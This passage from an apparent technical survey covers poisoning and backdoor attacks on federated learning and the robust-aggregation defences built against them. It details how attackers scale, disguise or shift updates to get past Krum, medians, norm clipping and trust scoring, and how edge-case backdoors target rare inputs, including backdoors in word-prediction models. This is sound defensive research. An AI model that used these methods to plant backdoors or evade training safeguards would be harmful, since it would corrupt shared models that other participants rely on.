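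A server that can read individual updates will easily spot one scaled by 100, but secure aggregation prevents it from reading them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argued that inspection would not help much even without secure aggregation, because the attacker can add a term to the training loss that penalises unusual updates, or split the change among several clients. With five of 100 clients in a round, the attacker reached 50 per cent backdoor accuracy using updates of ordinary length. Rejecting models with low accuracy would have excluded many honest clients on CIFAR-10, where 28 of the 100 sent a model no better than guessing at least once.

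### Targeted poisoning under Krum and the median

Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues independently reached similar conclusions in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018). Their attacker controlled one of ten clients, all of which took part in every round, and tried to make the model classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The pictures came from Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothes and shoes. They divided these images at random so that the honest clients' data were alike, which should make a false update easier to spot.

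When the server took a plain mean and the attacker scaled his update by ten, the model was highly confident in the wrong answer after the third round and still learned the main task. But the attacker's update stood out by its distances from the others and its low accuracy on ordinary images. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore had him alternate between training steps towards the wrong answer and steps that aimed to keep accuracy on ordinary images high and his update close to the previous round's average honest update. The resulting updates were about as far from the honest updates as the honest updates were from each other.

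That similarity was enough to defeat Krum, which selected the attacker's update in 26 of 40 rounds. There was only one attacker, and Krum is meant to tolerate up to three among ten clients. A selected update gets all the weight, compared with a tenth under the mean, so a scaling factor of two was enough. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw the same effect with 1,000 clients in a round. Honest updates scatter widely, so if a few attackers submit models close to the current one, Krum is likely to select one of theirs.

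The coordinate-wise median did not stop the attack either. Even without scaling, the poisoned model gave the false answer with a confidence close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. The median stays within the range of the honest values in every coordinate, so the change that makes the model classify one sandal as a sneaker must fit inside that range. Bhagoji and colleagues' disguised version of the attack, which had succeeded against Krum, failed against the median.

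Changing the answer for one picture is much easier than planting a general backdoor. When Bhagoji and colleagues tried ten pictures under the plain mean, the simple attack lowered the model's ordinary accuracy, and only the alternating version avoided this. With 100 clients, a tenth of them taking part in each round, the false answer disappeared in some rounds when the attacker was absent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' main objection to the method was that it needs the attacker in every round to keep the backdoor in place. Bhagoji and colleagues objected in turn that model replacement doesn't work before the model has converged.

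Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the median also lowered their word predictor's accuracy when all clients were honest, from 19.3 to 16.2 per cent. They concluded that robust aggregation was poorly suited to federated learning because it discards what unusual clients contribute.

### Clipping and a little noise

Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried a defence borrowed from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model can reveal about any one participant. The server shrinks long updates and adds random noise to the average. With 1,000 clients per round, the attack still worked for some trigger sentences when five per cent of the clients were malicious. Tight limits on update length and heavy noise stopped the attack but greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

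Sun and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion in 2019. Their aim was only to stop backdoors, so they did not need as much noise as privacy requires. Their first measure was norm clipping with a bound $M$ on the length of every update:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \frac{\Delta_k}{\max(1, \lVert \Delta_k \rVert / M)}.$$

With $M = 3$, an update of length 2 passes unchanged and one of length 60 shrinks to a twentieth of its size. The server could instead reject updates longer than $M$, but an attacker who knows $M$ would then send an update of exactly that length, so Sun and colleagues treated the two methods as equivalent. As a second defence, they added a small amount of Gaussian noise to every weight.

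Neither clipping nor adding noise requires the server to compare updates or look for suspicious ones. Each client can clip its own update before secure aggregation, and the server can add noise to the sum. A malicious client would skip the clipping, so the protocol needs a cryptographic proof that every update is short enough. Sun and colleagues noted that efficient proofs were still a research problem.

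Sun and colleagues tested the defence on EMNIST digits from 3,383 writers, each acting as one client with about 100 images. The server picked 30 clients per round. The attacker wanted the model to classify chosen writers' 7s as 1s. Because handwriting differs, they counted each chosen writer as one backdoor task. Thirty tasks amounted to about 300 images. Unlike in the earlier studies, honest clients could hold the targeted images with the correct labels.

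Most of the experiments used one attacker at regular intervals to represent a given share of malicious clients. One attacker in every round corresponds to 3.3 per cent of all clients, or about 113 writers, and one in every tenth round to 0.33 per cent, or about 11. Random selection gave similar results, slightly less favourable to the attacker. Even without a defence, the attack's success depended largely on the share of malicious clients, and the attack weakened when that share fell below one per cent.

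Sun and colleagues also compared 10, 20, 30 and 50 backdoor tasks with a clipping bound of 10, and found that the attack became harder with each increase. They reasoned that with more tasks, a network of fixed size has to fit more exceptions while still working on the main task, and honest clients hold more correctly labelled examples that undo the attacker's work.

The attacker in these tests knew the bound $M$. He kept his change below $M/\beta$ during training, then scaled it up by $\beta$ to length $M$. With 30 clients, bounds of 3, 5 and 10 limited his change before scaling to 0.1, 0.17 and 0.33 per round. In most rounds, nine in ten honest updates were shorter than 2, so a bound of 3 hardly affected them. At that bound, the attack largely failed even with one attacker in every round, and main-task accuracy stayed almost the same. A bound of 5 was too loose on its own, but adding noise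 weakened the attack further with little loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues call the noise level of 0.025 a variance in their text and a standard deviation in a plot, and they give no rule for choosing the noise level or the bound.

Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated the test with a different backdoor, a single white pixel, and one attacker among 24 clients per round. Backdoor accuracy was 88 per cent without a defence, 37 per cent with a clipping bound of 5, and 7 per cent with a bound of 3. Adding noise to the bound of 5 reduced it to 16 per cent. Clipping was much less effective on Reddit text, where backdoor accuracy remained at 60 to 70 per cent. The difference is not due to the text alone, because the bound was looser, at 10, and only about ten clients took part per round, which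 gave the attacker a larger share.

### What clipping limits

Suppose $m$ equally weighted clients take part in a round, $a$ of them are malicious, and $\eta = 1$. After clipping, the attackers together can move the shared model by at most

$$b = \frac{aM}{m}.$$

This rules out replacement in one round unless the backdoored model is very close to the current one. With 30 clients, one attacker and $M = 3$, the attacker can move the model by at most 0.1. If the backdoored model lies at a distance of 2, he would need an update of length 60.

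Clipping limits the length of an update but not its direction, so an attacker can push the model the same way every round. If nothing moves it back, he covers a distance of $Tb$ in $T$ rounds, and the distance of 2 takes 20 rounds. A backdoor may require moving the model less far. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured a length of 53.3 for the "pasta from Astoria is delicious" update after scaling it by 80, so the model had to move by about 0.67. It had to move by 1.12 with the rarer answer "palatable", and by 0.33 with "tastes" in place of "is". With 100 equal clients per round and a bound of 15, one attacker could move the model by 0.15 per round and cover these distances in five, eight and three rounds.

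Honest training can move the model back, and a simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let $z_t$ be the distance the model has moved in the attacker's direction, and suppose that honest clients undo a fraction $r$ of it in each round:

$$z_{t+1} = (1 - r)\,z_t + b.$$

If $r$ is above zero, the distance levels off at $b/r$. If an attacker takes part only every tenth round, the distance reaches at most $b/(1 - (1-r)^{10})$, just after his turn. For $b = 0.1$, the results are as follows.

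| Share undone per round | Attacker in every round | Attacker in every tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | levels off at 1.0 | at most 0.15 |
| 1 per cent | levels off at 10 | at most 1.05 |
| none | 30 after 300 rounds, still growing | 3 after 300 rounds, still growing |

Real training is less regular than this, because a neural network's loss does not pull the weights back by a constant fraction. But the calculation fits Sun and colleagues' findings that rare attackers did worse, as did attackers whose targets overlapped with honest data. Halving the clipping bound halves every entry in the table, but it does not stop the growth in the last row. A very small bound would delay the attacker for a long time, but it would also shorten the honest updates and slow training.

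The data honest clients hold therefore matters as much as the clipping bound. In the EMNIST experiments, honest clients could hold correctly labelled 7s by the targeted writers, and every round of training on these worked against the backdoor. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, no honest client had a picture with the backdoor feature. This difference probably partly explains why the two groups judged clipping so differently, although their tasks, bounds and numbers of attackers also differed.

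Sun and colleagues wrote that an attacker who can expect to take part in several rounds might find a better strategy under a norm bound, and that even their single-round attack might not be the worst possible. Researchers nevertheless continued to study attacks confined to one round. *CRFL* (2021), which describes a defence with a mathematical guarantee, assumes that each malicious client attacks only once, all in the same round.

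### Why the question seemed nearly settled

By the end of 2019, clipping had barely reduced accuracy on a realistic dataset, did not depend on comparing clients' updates, and held against an attacker who knew its settings. It was much simpler than Krum and the median, yet it had worked with a malicious client in every round, while they had failed against targeted attacks with a single malicious client. An attacker also seemed to need an implausible number of devices. If success falls off below one per cent of clients, he would have to control about 100,000 of ten million phones.

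This evidence was limited to one digit-recognition task and to attacks that honest data could correct. Within a year, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Attack of the Tails* that edge-case backdoors, which target rare inputs, could get past clipping even when attackers took part in only one round in ten. The backdoors became weaker when honest clients held some of the same rare inputs with correct labels.

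## Poisoning hidden in honest variation, and the repaired rules (2019–2023)

Clipping works against an attacker who needs a long update, but an attacker can defeat Krum, the median and the trimmed mean without sending anything unusual. The more the honest updates vary, the further the output of these rules can be from the honest mean. From 2019, several groups worked out how much damage an attacker could do within that distance. They studied untargeted poisoning, which robust aggregation is meant to stop.

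### A shift of one standard deviation

*A Little Is Enough* describes an attack in which all the malicious clients send the same vector. For each weight, the vector's entry is the honest clients' mean $\mu$ plus $z$ times their standard deviation $\sigma$, with $z$ around 1. If the clients the attacker controls have data like everyone else's, he can estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from them without seeing any honest updates.

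Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious, $z = 1$, and the honest values for each weight follow a normal distribution. About six of the 40 honest clients will then send a value even higher than the false one, so the false value does not stand out. Its effect depends on the rule:

- The plain mean moves by $10/50 = 0.2\sigma$.
- The median moves by about $0.32\sigma$. With ten false values on the high side, it lies between the 25th and 26th lowest honest values instead of the 20th and 21st.
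- The trimmed mean with $b = 10$ moves by about $0.31\sigma$. The ten lowest values that it drops are all honest, but the ten highest include only four false ones. Six false values therefore remain in the average.
- Krum moves by the full $1\sigma$, because it selects a false update.

Krum fails because the false updates are identical. Over $d$ weights, the squared distance between two honest updates is about $2d\sigma^2$. Between a false and an honest update it is $(1 + z^2)d\sigma^2$, which is also $2d\sigma^2$ when $z = 1$. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its 38 nearest updates and selects the update with the lowest total. In units of $d\sigma^2$, an honest update scores $38 \times 2 = 76$. A false update has nine identical copies at distance zero, so only 29 honest neighbours add to its score, which is $29 \times 2 = 58$. By this calculation, Krum would select a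 false update for any $z$ up to about 1.27.

*A Little Is Enough* reports a test on CIFAR-10 with a fifth of the clients malicious and $z = 1$. Its version of the trimmed mean averages the values nearest to the median, as in the second step of Bulyan. The calculated shifts put the rules in the same order as the measured losses:

| Rule | Calculated shift | Loss of accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
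| Plain mean | $0.20\sigma$ | 28 per cent |
| Mean of the values nearest the median | $0.52\sigma$ | 45 per cent |
| Bulyan | $0.87\sigma$ | 52 per cent |
| Krum | $1.00\sigma$ | 66 per cent |

The losses must be relative, since accuracy without an attack was only 59.6 per cent. Krum's accuracy under attack was therefore about 20 per cent. That is close to the 20.9 per cent measured in a separate run where every client shifted its weights by $1\sigma$, as would be expected if Krum selected a false update in nearly every round. The paper reports one figure for each setting and no measure of spread, so the gap between 45 and 52 per cent may be due to chance, but the gap between Krum and the plain mean is too large for that.

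A plain mean did best here because it dilutes the false updates with all the honest ones, though it has no protection against a single extreme value.

Each shift is small, but it points the same way in every round, whereas the noise from honest clients changes direction. In the example, the median's random error is about $0.2\sigma$ per round. If nothing pushed the weights back, 100 rounds of noise would add up to about $2\sigma$, while 100 rounds of the attack would add up to $32\sigma$.

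With more attackers, $z$ can be larger. *A Little Is Enough* works through the case of 24 malicious clients among 50, where the false value becomes the median if at least two honest clients send something higher. It calculates $z = 1.75$ by treating these two as a fraction of all 50 clients. But only 26 clients are honest, and using 2/26 instead gives a $z$ of about 1.43. The attack still works at 1.75 because the median then usually falls near the top of the honest range, even if it isn't the false value.

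An attacker can also hide a backdoor within the same margin. With $z = 0.2$ and 12 of 51 clients malicious, a patch in the corner of an MNIST image produced the attacker's answer at least 99.9 per cent of the time under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, compared with 36.9 per cent under the plain mean.

### Searching for the largest shift a rule accepts

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), Fang, Cao and colleagues tailored their attack to the server's aggregation rule. In each round, the attacker estimates whether each weight is about to rise or fall, then chooses updates that push the server's result as far as possible the other way. Against the median and the trimmed mean, the attacker sends values at or just beyond the edge of the range of honest clients' values.

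The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and each result was averaged over 50 trials. The attacker knew the aggregation rule but saw only his own clients' data. For a neural network on MNIST, the error rate rose from 11 to 75 per cent under Krum, from 6 to 14 per cent under the trimmed mean, and from 6 to 28 per cent under the median. On Fashion-MNIST, the model trained with Krum had an error rate of 90 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. The trimmed mean and the median did much worse on microscope images of colorectal cancer tissue, where their error rates rose from 17 per cent to 69 and 57 per cent respectively.

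Random false updates with the same mean and spread as the honest ones had little effect in most tests, so the damage comes from pushing in a consistent direction. Fang and colleagues also found that error rates under the median and the trimmed mean rose as the clients' data became more different. These results are consistent with the convergence theorems, which bound the error only up to an unspecified constant. An error rate of 28 per cent can satisfy such a bound.

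Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine* (2021), caused larger losses by fixing a harmful direction and searching for the longest step along it that the rule would still accept. If the attacker does not know the rule, he keeps his update within the distances that separate honest updates from each other. The table gives the losses, in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an image network, when a fifth of the clients were malicious and the attacker saw no honest updates.

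| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Shared shift (*A Little Is Enough*) | Fang and colleagues, rule known | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, rule unknown | Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, rule known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 30.2 | 43.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6 | 19.7 | 11.2 | 31.7 | 35.3 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 30.0 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 19.4 | 12.9 | 38.7 | 45.0 |
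| Median | 65.5 | 19.7 | 12.6 | 39.5 | 39.1 |

Each figure is the mean of three runs. In one comparison, an attacker who could not see the honest updates did 3.9 points better than one who could, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attributed to chance. Differences of a few points in the table are therefore weak evidence, but losses of 30 to 45 points are much larger than that.

The accuracy losses depended heavily on the task. On MNIST, no attack lowered accuracy under the median by more than 4.4 points. Losses were also smaller when the server picked only ten of the 50 clients per round, because many rounds then included few malicious clients. With this sampling, the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 under the trimmed mean shrank by 31.8 points.

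### Why the server needs a memory

All the rules attacked so far ignore updates from earlier rounds. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) proved that no such rule can be fully accurate, even if all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

To see why, suppose each of 100 clients sends one number per round, and in every round about ten send 1 and the others send 0. Everyone may be honest, with each client's noisy gradient coming out as 1 a tenth of the time, so that the true mean is 0.1. Or ten attackers may always send 1 while the honest clients always send 0, so that the true mean is 0. Without a record of which client sent what, the server cannot tell these cases apart, however many rounds it runs. It can if it averages each client's numbers over time, because all 100 averages approach 0.1 in the first case, while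 in the second ten stay at 1 and ninety at 0.

The theorem covers every rule whose result stays the same when the server shuffles the clients' names in each round. This includes Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both kinds of median. For any such rule there is a strongly convex problem on which the loss stays above its minimum by at least the order of

$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\delta$ is the share of malicious clients, $\sigma^2$ now stands for the variance of one honest client's gradient noise, and $\mu$ for how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the share of attackers doubles this error, and further rounds of training do not reduce it.

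Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is client momentum. Instead of its latest gradient $g_i$, each client sends a running average

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i,$$

in which older gradients count for less and less. Averaging shrinks the honest noise, but it does not shrink a shift that the attackers repeat in every round. If the noise is independent from round to round, the standard deviation of the average is $\sqrt{(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)}$ times that of a single gradient. For $\beta = 0.9$ the factor is 0.23, so a shift of one original standard deviation is now 4.4 standard deviations from the honest mean, and for $\beta = 0.99$ it is 14. To hide again, the attacker has to shrink his shift by the same factor. The server cannot raise $\beta$ indefinitely, because the model changes during training and old gradients go out of date.

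They combined momentum with a new rule, centred clipping. The server starts from a guess $v$, normally the result of the previous round, and computes

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

Ordinary norm clipping limits an update's distance from zero, whereas centred clipping limits its distance from the previous result, which is usually much shorter. With centred clipping, one client can move $v$ by at most $\tau/n$, so five attackers among 25 can move it by at most $0.2\tau$. One pass is usually enough, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of clients.

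With momentum and a suitable rule, the error does go to zero as training continues, provided that the honest clients' data are alike. After $T$ rounds it is of the order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)}.$$

For 25 clients, the bracketed term is 0.04 without attackers and 0.24 with five attackers. Ignoring constants, training therefore needs about six times as many rounds to reach the same accuracy.

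Karimireddy and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, running each experiment at least twice. Most tests had five malicious clients, and one had 11. Momentum improved nearly every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all the tests. Against the shared shift, its accuracy was very close to that reached without attackers.

The guarantee for centred clipping is much weaker than these results. It holds only when the fraction of malicious clients, $\delta$, is at most a tenth, and it bounds the squared error by $4000\,\delta\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ is the bound on the average squared distance between two honest updates. With one attacker in a hundred clients, the error bound is 40 times $\rho^2$. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, so the theorem shows how the error grows with the number of attackers but not how large it will be.

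Momentum also assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout. If a different group can be malicious in each round, the lower limit applies to every algorithm, even those with memory. The method therefore suits a group of hospitals that take part in every round, but not phones that take part only once, because they have no history to average.

### When honest clients disagree

Momentum removes noise but not lasting differences between clients. A hospital with unusual patients sends unusual updates in every round, just as an attacker does. Rules based on the middle of the updates can fail even without an attacker. If half the clients hold the value 1 and half hold −1, the mean is 0, but Krum returns 1 or −1.

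Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) measured this on MNIST in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. One test used 20 honest clients with differing data, and each digit was rarer than the one before it. Another used balanced digits, but five of the 25 clients were malicious and copied one honest client's updates. Copying makes that client's data count several times over, and checking updates one at a time cannot detect it. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

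| Rule | No attackers, rare digits | Five of 25 copy one honest client |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 91.5 |

In the first test, models trained with Krum and the two medians learned to recognise only the two or three most common digits. The copying attack worked only because the clients' data differed; when their data were alike, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent under every rule.

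The paper's proposed repair, bucketing, makes the updates more alike before the server applies its usual rule. The server shuffles the updates at random, divides them into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket, and passes the averages to Krum or a median. Chen and colleagues had used batches in a similar way for the geometric median. The average squared distance between honest buckets is $s$ times smaller than between single honest updates, but one attacker spoils a whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can grow by the same factor. With 20 clients, four attackers and $s = 2$, up to four of the ten buckets are bad, which a median can still tolerate. With $s = 3$ there are seven buckets, and four bad ones would be a majority.

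Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, objected that the guarantee for bucketing holds only on average over the random shuffles, and that a single bad shuffle can do much worse. Their method, nearest-neighbour mixing, involves no chance. The server replaces every update with the average of the $n - f$ updates nearest to it, counting the update itself:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} \Delta_{i:j},$$

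where $\Delta_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th nearest update to $\Delta_i$. It then applies an ordinary robust rule to the mixed vectors.

In the earlier example, the honest updates are A = (1, 3), B = (2, 1), C = (3, 2) and D = (4, 2), the false one is E = (−20, 22), and $f = 1$. The four updates nearest to each honest update, counting itself, are A, B, C and D, so all four become their average, (2.5, 2), which is the honest mean. E becomes the average of E, A, B and C, which is (−3.5, 7). Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median now all return (2.5, 2).

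Mixing helps less against attackers who stay close to the honest updates. With 10 of 50 clients malicious and a shared shift of just under $1\sigma$, each honest update is slightly closer to the false updates than to the other honest ones, so every average of 40 updates includes all ten false ones. Each mixed vector then moves by about $(10/40)\sigma = 0.25\sigma$, which is a quarter of Krum's error without mixing and only slightly more than the plain mean's error.

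Mixing also improves $\kappa$, the robustness coefficient that Allouah and colleagues introduced in this paper and Bareilles and colleagues later used. For Krum and the medians alone, $\kappa$ stays around 1 or above even with very few attackers. With mixing, it shrinks in proportion to the attackers' share, $f/n$, which is the best possible order. Mixing requires the server to compare every pair of updates, as Krum does, and to have an upper bound on $f$. In Allouah and colleagues' experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, mixing clearly outperformed earlier methods, including bucketing.

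### The error that no rule can remove

Even the best rule leaves some error when honest clients disagree. Let $L_i$ be the loss on client $i$'s data and $L_H$ the average loss of the honest clients $H$. Assume that at every setting $w$ of the weights their gradients spread around the mean gradient by at most $G^2$:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H} \lVert \nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2.$$

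Allouah and colleagues, building on the theorem in the bucketing paper, state that no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient of the honest loss smaller than the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2.$$

The remaining error thus grows with the share of attackers times the spread of the honest clients.

Suppose 20 hospitals train a model with one weight, $w$, and up to four of them may be malicious. Each hospital's loss is $(w - a_i)^2/2$, which is smallest at $w = a_i$. Twelve hospitals report $a_i = 0$, four report −1 and four report +1. If the four that report +1 are lying, the best weight for the honest hospitals is their mean, $-4/16 = -0.25$. If the four that report −1 are lying, it is $+0.25$. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so any weight it chooses will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them. Choosing 0 gives the smallest worst-case error.

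In both cases $G^2 = 0.1875$ and the squared gradient that remains is at least $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, a third of $G^2$. This is the same fraction, $f/(n-2f)$, that limits $\kappa$ in a single round, but here it applies to the trained model. For other numbers of attackers among 20 clients it gives:

| Malicious clients | Remaining squared gradient, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.06\,G^2$ |
| 2 | $0.13\,G^2$ |
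| 4 | $0.33\,G^2$ |
| 8 | $2\,G^2$ |

If the extreme hospitals reported −2 and +2 instead, $G^2$ would be four times as large and the weight would be off by 0.5. Using 2,000 hospitals in the same proportions would not reduce this error. Neither would more training rounds or a longer memory, because the hospitals report the same thing every time. More patients per hospital would not help either, unlike in Yin and colleagues' setting, where all clients sample the same distribution.

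Allouah and colleagues also proved an upper bound for training by gradient descent with any rule that has coefficient $\kappa$. After $T$ steps, the squared gradient is at most

$$4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(L_H(w_0) - L^*)}{T},$$

where $L$ measures how quickly the gradient can change, $w_0$ is the starting point and $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The second term disappears with longer training. With nearest-neighbour mixing, the first is of the same order as the lower limit, so only a constant factor is left for a better rule to gain.

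The limit is weaker if one set of weights suits every client. No single weight can satisfy the hospitals in the example, which want −1, 0 and +1, but a large network may have enough capacity to fit all the clients' data at once. With weights that do so, every honest gradient is zero, so there is no disagreement for an attacker to hide in. The bucketing paper proves that training can reach the exact optimum in this case. Even when the limit does apply, it concerns the slope of the average loss and does not show how much accuracy an attacker can take away.

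### Giving the server some trusted data

The hospital example has no solution because the server has no information except what the clients report. Fang and colleagues tried giving the server a small validation set and rejecting updates that raised the model's error or loss on it. This worked well against their attack on the trimmed mean but not against their attack on Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr later broke the trimmed-mean version by making the false updates large enough to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing.

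FLTrust (2021) uses trusted data to judge the direction of an update. The server holds a small clean dataset, trains on it in every round as a client would, and obtains a reference update $\Delta_0$. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EnCAgg*, summarise the method, it then compares the clients' updates with this reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The similarity becomes the client's trust score, with negative values set to zero:

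$$c_i = \max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\big), \qquad F = \frac{1}{\sum_i c_i}\sum_i c_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i.$$

The server rescales every update to the length of the reference, so an attacker gains nothing by sending a long update. It gives no weight to updates that point away from the reference. The reference does not come from the clients, so the method does not rely on most of them being honest.

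An attacker can still push the model sideways. Suppose the reference is (1, 0), 16 clients send exactly that, and four attackers send (0.6, 0.8). Each attacker's update scores 0.6, and the combined update is about (0.95, 0.10). The model makes nearly all its normal progress but also drifts sideways by a tenth of the reference length in each round. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can get past such methods by imitating the direction of honest updates, and that honest clients with varied data also point in different directions, which makes the scores less accurate.

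The clean data must also resemble the clients' data. If the server's dataset contains no images from an unusual hospital, that hospital's honest update may get a low score. Obtaining clean data can also be difficult when privacy was the reason for using federated learning.

### How well the repairs contain untargeted poisoning

When clients' data are alike, the repaired rules remove most of the damage. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed one called divide-and-conquer, which finds the direction in which the updates differ most and removes those that lie farthest along it. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, the strongest attack cost the best earlier rule up to 36.8 points of accuracy, while theirs lost at most 6.1. On MNIST the figures were 4.4 and 1.9. These results include an attack they designed against their own rule, which makes them more convincing than tests against older attacks alone. On FEMNIST,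 a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, they claim a substantial improvement only against attackers who cannot see the honest updates.

Later attacks exploit further weaknesses. *PoisonedFL* (2024) points out that earlier attacks coordinate the malicious clients within a round but not across rounds, so their effects partly cancel. It proposes an attack that stays consistent over many rounds. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces an attack that lowers accuracy by 8 to 10 per cent more than earlier ones, and concludes that existing defences should not be regarded as secure. *XFED* (2026) presents an attack on robust rules that does not require the malicious clients to collude.

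Recent defences must also handle attackers who change their behaviour during training. In the tests for *EnCAgg*, by Zhang and colleagues, each malicious client decides each round whether to poison or behave honestly, so the number of false updates varies. A rule that always discards a fixed number will therefore remove honest updates when few are false and miss false ones when many are. *EnCAgg* reduces the updates to two dimensions, groups nearby ones, and uses a few clients known to be honest to identify the honest group. Zhang and colleagues report better results than the methods they compared it with on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and MIND, a news-recommendation dataset. The method needs no clean dataset, but the server must know at least two clients that are certain to be honest. A consortium of hospitals might be able to vouch for two of its members, but a server without lasting identifiers for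 its phones could not.

Differences between clients' data remain the main difficulty. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues concluded in 2025 that these differences undermine robust aggregation, as expected from the lower limit. Raj and colleagues found in 2026 that defences are also hard to compare, because studies still use different datasets, ways of dividing the data, attack settings and measures of success. A six-point loss averaged over three runs, with similar clients and a fixed fifth of them attacking, does not predict the loss in a network of hospitals whose patients differ.

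## Why targeted errors may be impossible to rule out (2020–2024)

The guarantees for robust aggregation limit the average loss, and rare inputs hardly affect an average. If the attacker's chosen inputs make up 0.1 per cent of the data, like the green cars in the earlier example, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. A test set of 10,000 images is too small to reveal this drop, because the standard error for a model with 90 per cent accuracy is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/10{,}000}$, or 0.3 points. The operator would need 360,000 test images to reduce the standard error to 0.05 points, half the maximum drop.

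A bound on the average loss leaves the same gap. If training ends with an average loss within 0.01 of the minimum, the loss on the chosen inputs can still be 10 higher than it should be. For classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so a rise of 10 divides that probability by about 22,000.

### The same update from an honest client and an attacker

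The server could measure accuracy on the rare inputs separately, but it would have to know which inputs to test and what the correct answers are. Often only the clients know this, and the server cannot tell whether they are honest.

Suppose one client holds pictures of a handwritten symbol that looks like a 7, all labelled 1. The client may be an honest clerk in a region where people write 1 this way, or an attacker who collected 7s and changed the labels. Either way, the client trains as instructed, so its update depends only on the starting weights $w_t$, its dataset $D$ and the random choices made in training. These can be the same in both cases, so the updates can be identical. Nobody else has pictures of the symbol, so the other clients' updates are the same too. Any aggregation rule will therefore produce the same model for the clerk as for the attacker.

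Let $q$ be the probability that this model classifies the symbol as a 1, allowing for any randomness in the rule. The model is wrong with probability $1-q$ if the client is honest and at least $q$ if the client is an attacker. Under any rule, then, the probability of error is at least one half in one of the two cases. Remembering earlier rounds does not help, because in every round the attacker can send what the clerk would have sent.

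The argument extends to groups. If up to $f$ clients may be malicious, the server cannot both learn a pattern that only $f$ honest clients hold and reject the same pattern when $f$ attackers invent it. To be completely safe, it would have to ignore everything that $f$ or fewer clients support. If one in a thousand of ten million phones may be malicious, the server would have to ignore every dialect word and handwriting style with 10,000 users or fewer.

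The argument fails if the server has other information about the symbol. It might hold trusted examples, or someone might vouch for the clerk. Other honest clients might also hold the same inputs with correct labels, as they could in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The server might also detect an attacker whose update no plausible dataset would produce. Defences that certify individual predictions are a partial exception, since they can prove that a few clients cannot change a given prediction, but this also means that a few honest clients cannot correct it if it is wrong.

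### Edge-case backdoors

Wang and colleagues designed attacks around inputs that honest clients hardly ever hold. They define a $p$-edge-case set as a set of labelled examples $(x, y)$ with

$$0 < P(x) \le p$$

for some small $p$, where $P(x)$ is the probability of the input and the label can be anything. They leave out inputs with probability zero because these are easier to recognise as foreign to the data.

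The definition is hard to apply because any particular photograph has a tiny probability and nobody knows the true distribution. For digits, Wang and colleagues estimated the probabilities with a statistical model of a trained network's internal features. By this measure, 7s from old Swedish church records were far less probable than ordinary test digits. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that almost any images from outside the dataset would pass such a test.

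The experiments covered five tasks:

| Dataset | Clients in total | Clients per round | Rare inputs | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | truck |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | people in traditional Cretan dress | an unrelated class |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 | 10 | praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | negative |
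| Reddit posts | 80,000 | 100 | sentences about Athens | an unfavourable last word |

People would find these inputs easy. Training started from models that already worked fairly well, such as a CIFAR-10 model with 77.7 per cent accuracy.

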